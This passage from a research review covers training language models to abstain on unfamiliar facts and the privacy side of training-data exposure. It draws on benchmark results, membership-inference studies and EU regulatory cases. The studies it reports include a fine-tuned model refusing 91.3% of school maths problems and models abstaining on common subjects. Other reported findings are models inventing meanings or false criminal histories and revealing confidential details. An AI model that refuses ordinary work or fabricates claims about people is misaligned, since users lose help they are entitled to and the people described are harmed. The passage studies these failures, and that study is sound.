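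The figure most likely describes the whole test set. The other possibility is that Pythia passes the test about as often whether or not a question has a supporting document. That would be worse for exposure labels, because finding a document would then be almost no evidence of whether the model can answer.

Supervised fine-tuning gives a rough idea of how many more questions Pythia could have answered correctly. It added 957 correct answers, equal to 13% of the 7,330 supported questions that Pythia hadn't answered correctly when prompted, though some of the gain may come from changes in format.

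### Should a model answer what it saw but can't recall?

Those 7,330 questions make up 65% of the test set and outnumber the unsupported ones twelve to one. How this group is labeled therefore matters much more than finding the facts the corpus lacks.

The argument for the label "answer" is that the model may have stored the fact and only need practice recalling it. Calderon and colleagues found that the largest models had stored nearly all the facts tested but often failed to recall them, which makes the argument plausible for those models.

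The argument for the "abstain" label comes from research on fine-tuning with unfamiliar facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than examples that matched what it already knew, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned the new facts. Research summarized in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests that this may happen because learning a new fact also makes the words of its answer more probable in unrelated contexts.

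The choice of label also affects how a model handles other unfamiliar questions. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's wrong answers tend to resemble the replies it saw for unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. A model learns to answer unfamiliar questions confidently if those replies were confident, but it can learn to say "I don't know" if they said that instead.

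In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on reference answers to factual questions, so every question had the label "answer". They then tested the model on four question sets without letting it look anything up. Wrong answers rose from 61.4% to 78.7%, while correct answers fell slightly, from 22.7% to 21.3%.

In all this research, "new" and "unfamiliar" describe what the model knows, not what its corpus contains. A fact that appeared once and left no usable trace is new to the model, so "abstain" is the safer label for it. "Answer" makes more sense for a fact that the model has stored. A corpus search would return the same result for both kinds of fact. Pythia-12B is far smaller than GPT-5 and was trained on far less text, so most of the 7,330 questions are probably about facts it has not stored, though a leading model might have stored most of them.

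The case for a behavioural test is especially strong for choosing which facts to fine-tune a model on. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes research in which fine-tuning on facts the model would probably get right improved test accuracy and preserved its earlier knowledge better than fine-tuning on all the facts.

A developer could also avoid conflicting labels by training only on questions where both labels agree. This would leave plenty of examples of answering but few of abstaining. TIP-TriviaQA's training set would provide at most 1,770 examples of abstaining, minus any questions whose answers Pythia can guess.

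### Questions about things that don't exist

Invented subjects offer an unlimited supply of facts that no model has seen. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 invented subjects by recombining parts of real names. For example, they turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" and created a historical event called "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names with no exact match in the Dolma corpus.

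Absence from the corpus is much easier to establish for these names than for trivia. When the researchers checked a subset more thoroughly, a web search suggested that 4.6% of the names referred to something real, and 6.9% had a variant in the corpus. Removing these names didn't change the findings.

Jung and Gonen asked 23 models about the names and counted any reply other than an abstention as a hallucination. Models hallucinated much more often when the question assumed that the named thing existed. The table shows hallucination rates for about 1,000 invented technical terms.

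| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |

Larger models weren't always less likely to invent meanings. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 invented a meaning for 50.9% of the terms, almost twice the rate of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In a sample of 64 replies that abstained, 17% also made a false claim about something related.

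Jung and Gonen used the names for testing. Training a model on them might teach it to recognize odd names instead of gaps in its knowledge. Human raters found the invented events and works less specific than rare real ones, which would make the invented ones easier to spot.

Refusals could also spread to real but obscure subjects. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, abstention rates for invented names correlated at 0.78 with those for rare real names, compared with 0.31 for common ones. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented names can stand in for rare subjects in tests. In training, this similarity is a risk, because a model may know something about a rare subject and should then answer. The models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common ones.

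Events after a model's training cut-off are another source of unseen facts, and they have realistic names. But models sometimes guess the outcome or find it in related text, as GPT-OSS 120B may have done on *DeclineCraft*. A model trained to refuse questions about these events might learn to refuse any question that mentions a recent date, even when it knows the answer.

### Reading familiarity from inside the model

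Instead of searching the corpus, a developer can look for signs in the model's activations that it is on unfamiliar ground. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the scores that a model gives to every possible first token of its reply. They calculated

margin = highest score for a token that starts an answer − highest score for a token that starts a refusal

A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and its sign correctly predicted what the model did in 97.6% of cases. Across ten models and three datasets, the margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models tended to answer those.

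The margin is roughly a sum of contributions from the model's components. Nguyen and colleagues identified the components, typically about 5% of the total, that most affected the decision. Of these, the ones that favour answering mostly act in earlier layers, while the ones that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier using these components' activations made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin alone, and made 2.5 times fewer unnecessary refusals.

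However, the questions were unanswerable because they had no definite answer or because a passage lacked the necessary information, not because the model had failed to learn a fact. The classifier that An and colleagues used to filter trivia questions comes closer to addressing unlearned facts, and it also helped Llama 3 on other datasets. The combined score for helpfulness and truthfulness was 30.7 on SimpleQA, compared with 25.4 for R-Tuning, and 64.0 on Natural Questions, compared with 58.7.

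Signals like these are more likely to reflect what a model can recall than what it saw in training. Kusuma and colleagues found that Pythia's output probabilities were nearly the same for supported and unsupported questions, and concluded that these probabilities are a poor guide to when it should refuse. But Pythia couldn't answer most of the supported questions either, so its probabilities should be similar for both groups if they depend on recall.

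### Rewards that need no labels

Reinforcement learning can teach abstention without sorting the questions beforehand. In Wei and colleagues' TruthRL, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The model writes several replies to each question, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

Suppose one of four replies abstains and the other three are wrong. The average reward is −0.75, so training encourages the abstention. If instead two replies are correct, one is wrong and one abstains, the average is 0.25, and training discourages the abstention. The reward is Terven and colleagues' scoring rule with τ = ½ and all values doubled, so the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

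The reward still requires reference answers to check replies against, but it doesn't fix in advance which questions the model should refuse. As the model learns, a question that first favoured abstaining can come to favour answering. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four question sets without retrieval.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
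| Reference answers to every question | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning with behavioural labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward of 1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL and R-Tuning abstained about equally often, but TruthRL gave far more correct answers. It also did less harm to performance on other tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, the R-Tuning model refused to answer 91.3%, while the TruthRL model solved 84.6%.

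Wei and colleagues then tried adding fixed labels. They marked a question as beyond the model's knowledge if none of 256 replies was correct, and gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on it. With retrieval, this lowered average truthfulness (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels staying the same while the model changes. Exposure labels would also stay the same, although nobody has tested them this way.

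#### Better answers or better refusals?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, asked how much of TruthRL's success comes from choosing the right questions to refuse. Comparing methods that answer different numbers of questions can be misleading, so they fixed the coverage c, which is the share of questions answered. They then split the risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, into parts:

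risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the net number of errors that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of refused questions that the original model would have got wrong.

For example, suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it answers 80 questions and refuses 20, including 15 that it originally got wrong. Training also corrects a net 4 errors among the questions it still answers. Then A = 4/80 = 0.05 and D = 15/20 = 0.75, so the risk is 0.40/0.80 − 0.05 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.2625. This matches a direct count, since 40 − 15 − 4 = 21 errors remain among the 80 answers.

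D averaged 84.3% for TruthRL. Zhang and colleagues got 84.6% from the original model without further training, by withholding answers to the questions where its sampled replies disagreed most in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its risk by 5.1 percentage points on average. As with RETAIN, a gain that looks like better abstention can come largely from better answering.

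They therefore trained models only to answer accurately and added a separate classifier that reads the model's activations and withholds doubtful answers. At the same coverage, the average risk was 8.1 points lower than with R-Tuning and 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL. The advantage over TruthRL came entirely from Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, the average risk was 0.3 points higher. A separate classifier also lets a developer change how cautious the system is by moving a threshold. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstention changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

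Terven and colleagues also got their clearest gains from a separate component, a copy of Qwen3-14B trained to judge whether the original model's answers were correct. They trained it on 8,000 sample answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Filtering answers with this copy instead of the original model's own confidence raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, however, the system still scored slightly worse than it would have by refusing every question.

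Their attempts to improve abstention through reinforcement learning were inconclusive. One difficulty they point out is that when no reply in a group abstains, training has no abstention to reinforce. In that case, raising the penalty for answering lowers every reward in the group equally, so it has no effect on training.

### Using counts to decide when to search

Corpus counts have worked better for deciding when to look something up than for deciding when to refuse. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to decide when a model should consult Wikipedia. Before the model answers, the system counts how often the question's named entities appear in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus and retrieves passages if the average count is below 1,000. As the model writes, a small second model extracts the claims in each sentence. If the two entities in a claim never appear within 1,000 tokens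 of each other in the corpus, the system retrieves passages and has the model rewrite the sentence.

One question was about the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title was rare in the corpus, so the system searched and found the director, Xawery Żuławski. The model then named his mother as "Anna Żuławski". The two names never appeared together, so the system searched again, and the model corrected its answer to Małgorzata Braunek.

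The table shows the share of the system's answers that exactly matched the reference on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The other systems include some that always search and some that decide whether to search based on the model's own confidence or activations.

| Model and questions | No search | Best other system | Count-triggered search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 20.1% | 25.3% | 32.7% |
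| OLMo 2 7B, HotpotQA | 22.6% | 29.7% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5-chat, 2WikiMultihopQA | 50.1% | 51.0% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5-chat, HotpotQA | 37.7% | 42.9% | 48.4% |

GPT-5's training corpus is secret, so Min and colleagues used OLMo 2's as a substitute. The gains suggest that counts from one large corpus can help a model trained on another.

Some of the advantage of Min and colleagues' system probably comes from its better search queries, not just from the counts. It searches for the subject and relation, such as "Xawery Żuławski mother", and leaves out the doubtful answer. One of the other systems used the model's last sentence as its query, which can contain the error that needs correcting. That system scored only 21.1% with OLMo 2 7B on 2WikiMultihopQA, even though it searched after every sentence.

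Raising the cut-off for rare entities from 1,000 to 10 million also made little difference, with accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA staying between 32.2% and 32.7%. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points without the step that checks claims as the model writes them, and by 2.5 points without the initial check.

The setup requires a lot of storage and compute. The index for OLMo 2's corpus is about 28 terabytes and took roughly 100 hours to build on 128 processors.

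Errors in the counts do less harm when the counts trigger a search than they would if the counts were used as abstention labels. If a city appears in the corpus as "NYC" and the model writes "New York City", the system may find no match and search unnecessarily, which takes a little time. As an abstention label, the same false zero would train the model to refuse a question it could answer. Min and colleagues suggest that a model could also decline to answer when there is no support for a claim in the corpus, but they tested only searching.

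## Privacy: what exposure evidence reveals about people and data

A training corpus gathered from the web contains private people's details, so a method that can show whether the corpus contains a fact can also show whose details are in it. The privacy risk depends on who uses the method. A developer can search its own corpus and label thousands of questions without telling anyone what it found. Outside researchers need a public index or a membership test, and a stalker could use either just as effectively to check for someone's details.

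### When being in the data is the secret

Wu and Cao trace membership inference to genetics, where researchers showed that published summary statistics could reveal whether a person's genome was in a database. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to classifiers, using hospital discharge records as one of its datasets. If a clinic trains a model only on records of patients with one disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has the disease.

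A test accurate enough to label facts would threaten privacy. Suppose it classifies 95% of members and 95% of non-members correctly. A positive result then multiplies the odds of membership by 0.95/0.05 = 19. An employer who thought there was a 10% chance that a worker's record was in the clinic's data would raise that estimate to 68% after a positive result.

Existing tests for training data exposure perform poorly on pretraining text, so for now they pose little privacy risk and are of little help with labelling. They work much better on fine-tuning data, which is where a hospital or law firm is most likely to use its own records.

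Hiding token probabilities may not protect privacy much. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluates membership tests that use only a model's text. On Pythia 6.9B, three earlier tests of this kind had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.51. The paper's new test estimates each token's probability from its similarity in meaning to the token the model generates. Its AUROC was 0.64, the same as that of a test using the real probabilities. However, these figures come from WikiMIA, where members and non-members also differ in date.

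### Deduplication protects passages more than facts

Developers can make a model memorize less, which protects people but also removes evidence that outsiders could use. The easiest way is to remove repeated text. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated text from several models and looked for passages copied from the training data. A passage that appeared ten times in training came out about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Membership scores reached an AUROC of 0.90 on heavily repeated passages but were close to chance on passages that appeared once.

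A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on a deduplicated copy of C4 reproduced about a twentieth as much training text as a model of the same size trained on the original. Two of the three membership scores were less accurate for the model trained on deduplicated data, while the third, which uses another model for comparison, worked almost as well as it did for the original model.

Deduplication misses passages that differ slightly. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that put ten near-copies of a passage into the training data. Changing four tokens in each copy lowered a membership test's AUROC only from 0.90 to 0.87. Deduplication also leaves the same fact in place wherever writers have worded it differently, so it affects a developer's count of facts less than it affects an outsider's membership test. It also does nothing about sensitive text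 that appears only once. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that deduplication is not enough to remove sensitive text such as bank passwords or medical records.

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, argue against trying to reduce all memorization, because a model that memorizes facts hallucinates less. They would rather predict which sensitive passages a large model will memorize, and they tested whether smaller models could be used to do this. Of the passages that Pythia 12B could reproduce exactly, the 1.4-billion-parameter version could reproduce only 55%, and even the 6.9-billion-parameter version failed to reproduce a fifth. So even if a small model hasn't memorized someone's personal details, a developer can't assume that a larger one won't.

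### Differential privacy limits the evidence itself

Deduplication guarantees nothing to any particular person. Differential privacy does, by limiting how much one record can affect the finished model. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023), in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, give the standard definition. A randomized training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

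P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without the record. The δ term, usually tiny, allows a small violation of that limit. To meet the definition, developers usually cap the size of each example's gradient, so that no single example can move the weights far, and then add random noise.

The guarantee applies to every possible membership test. Let S be all the models on which a test would flag a certain text, and let D be the dataset that includes the text. The inequality then becomes

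true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 2 and ignoring δ, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can catch at most about 7.4% of members, because e^ε is about 7.4. The same factor limits evidence that a text was absent from the training data. In TIP-TriviaQA, 5.3% of questions are unsupported. If a text starts with a 5.3% chance of being unseen, no test result could raise that chance above about 29%, so an "abstain" label based on the test would still probably be wrong.

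*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Google model trained from the start with differential privacy at ε = 2. Its developers prompted it with the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorized continuations, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorized some. But the privacy guarantee applies to each 1,024-token sequence rather than each person. A document could appear up to seven times in the training mix, and each copy counts separately. With seven copies, the factor e^ε grows to e¹⁴, which is over a million and too large for the guarantee to mean anything in practice.

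VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, answered 11.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, which was trained without it. The two models differ in other ways too, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap.

Training with differential privacy also seems to make models hallucinate more. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, an average of 39.5% of the claims from VaultGemma, a privately trained model, were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data but is twice the size.

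Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must appear for a model to learn it by training GPT-2 on made-up facts for 15 passes. Without added noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With private training at ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them. These thresholds probably don't apply to large-scale training, since VaultGemma, trained with batches of about half a million sequences, learned some trivia at ε = 2. The direction of the effect still matters for labelling, because private training leaves more facts that the model has seen but can't recall. Ramesh and colleagues didn't test whether refusal training would help.

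A private model may also be worse at recognizing its own mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues trained image classifiers that could decline to answer. In an artificial example with one outlier among 1,000 ordinary points, stronger privacy made the classifier more confident in its wrong answer for the outlier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best method with ε = 3 had to decline about 80% of the images to match an ordinary classifier's accuracy. On pictures of clothing, it had to decline only 16%. Nobody has shown that language models lose as much, but these results give reason to doubt that behavioural signals can simply replace the exposure evidence that privacy removes.

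### Facts a model should keep to itself

Suppose one page in a corpus gives a private person's home address. The exposure label for a question about it is "answer", and the target reply is the address. Fine-tuning on that label would train the model to recite the address, even if the model could not produce it after pretraining. A behavioural label would do so only if the model could already produce the address.

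Wrong answers about private people are harmful too. According to *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025), models may invent attributes for people who rarely appear in their training data. The paper proposes treating a link between a person, a property and a value as personal data if someone can recover it from the model, which is close to testing whether the model has stored the fact.

How rarely a fact appears in training data is only a rough guide to whether it is private. An eighteenth-century poet's date of birth may appear on one page and harm nobody, while a celebrity's home address may appear on hundreds and a model still shouldn't give it out. A developer therefore needs to set a separate rule based on the person and the kind of information, and apply it before making exposure labels.

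Training a model to follow such a rule is harder than getting it to recognize private information. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) tested four models on 270 scenarios in which they were supposed to keep a detail confidential, and they revealed it in 24% to 39% of cases. Yet for every model, a simple classifier using the activations at the best layer separated private from non-private information perfectly.

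### What a refusal gives away

If a model abstained exactly when a fact was missing from its corpus, any user could test whether the corpus contained a fact by asking about it. Systems that look up documents before answering already reveal similar information. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, noticed that these systems often replied "I don't know" when the relevant document was missing. They argue that this reply is stronger evidence of absence than a wrong answer, since a system that can't answer probably found nothing relevant.

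*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also counts such replies as evidence against membership. With five questions per document, its method had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.99 across four models and three document collections. Both methods also use the content of answers, so their results don't measure what refusals reveal on their own. Membership is also easier to detect in retrieval than in pretraining, because a retrieved document is in the prompt when the model answers, whereas a pretraining page can be detected only if it left a trace in the weights.

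Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, showed that a classifier's final decision can reveal whether an example was in its training data, even without confidence scores. A language model's decision to answer or abstain may leak similar information, but no published study appears to have measured how much trained refusals reveal about the model's pretraining corpus.

Results from Kusuma and colleagues suggest that refusals would leak only a modest amount of information about the training data today. At most 594 of their RETAIN system's 1,950 or so refusals were on unsupported questions, so a refusal raised the chance that the document was missing from the training data from 5.3% to no more than about 30%. Better exposure labels would make refusals more revealing. Behavioural labels make them less revealing, because a model trained on them also refuses questions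 about facts that were in its training data but that it can't recall.

Correct answers can reveal more than refusals. If a model gives an unlisted phone number, the number was almost certainly in its training data, regardless of which labels the developer used. Refusing all requests for private details would prevent both answers and refusals from revealing what was in the training data, provided the model refuses in the same way whether or not it has seen the details.

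The wording of the refusal also matters. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a study of how to make models forget, includes "That hasn't been included in my training data" among its standard refusals. This reply is false if the model was trained on the information and then made to forget it. If the model gives the reply only when it is true, users can learn what the corpus lacks. "I can't share private details about people" avoids both problems.

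### What the law asks developers to disclose

European rules require some disclosure, but not enough to make exposure labels. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, asks larger providers to name their main public datasets and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. This summary could show that a developer scraped a newspaper's site, but not whether the corpus contains a particular obituary.

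Regulators have disagreed about whether a language model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models don't store any. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) disagrees, arguing that data can still be personal when nobody can read it directly in the weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a case-by-case approach in December 2024. It said a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. The board lists resistance to membership inference among the things a developer can test to show this. A membership inference test that worked well enough to make labels could therefore also weaken a developer's claim that its model is anonymous.

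The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also requires personal data to be accurate. The campaign group noyb cited this requirement in a complaint to Austria's data protection authority in April 2024, after ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, or block it without blocking other information about the person. Abstaining on questions about the date of birth would have stopped the false statements.

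A second complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, shows a harder case. A man had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. It also correctly gave his home town and number of children. ChatGPT had invented the murders, so a rule to abstain when a claim is absent from the corpus would have been right for that claim. But the question "Who is this person?" has no single exposure label, because one reply can mix true and false details. A developer would have to check each claim separately, as the count-triggered search system by Min and colleagues does.

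### Should training corpora be public?

Much of the evidence on exposure exists because some developers published their training data. Publishing the data also lets people search for their own names and ask for removal before the next training run, and lets outsiders check a developer's claims about what a model was trained on.

The case against a searchable corpus is that it helps strangers as much as it helps the people whose data it contains. Most of the text was already on the web, but an index makes scattered details easier to assemble and can preserve pages that their owners have deleted. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* notes that people may object when publicly available details about them turn up in a surprising context. Once others have downloaded a corpus, its publisher can't recall the copies, and removing a page doesn't change models already trained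 on it.

For research on average trends, a developer could keep the corpus closed and answer outsiders' queries with counts that have random noise added, a standard differentially private method. If removing one person can change a count by at most one, then with ε = 1 the reported count is off by one on average. That hardly matters for a fact with 10,000 mentions, but it hides the difference between zero and one, so outsiders couldn't use the counts to decide which facts the model had never seen.
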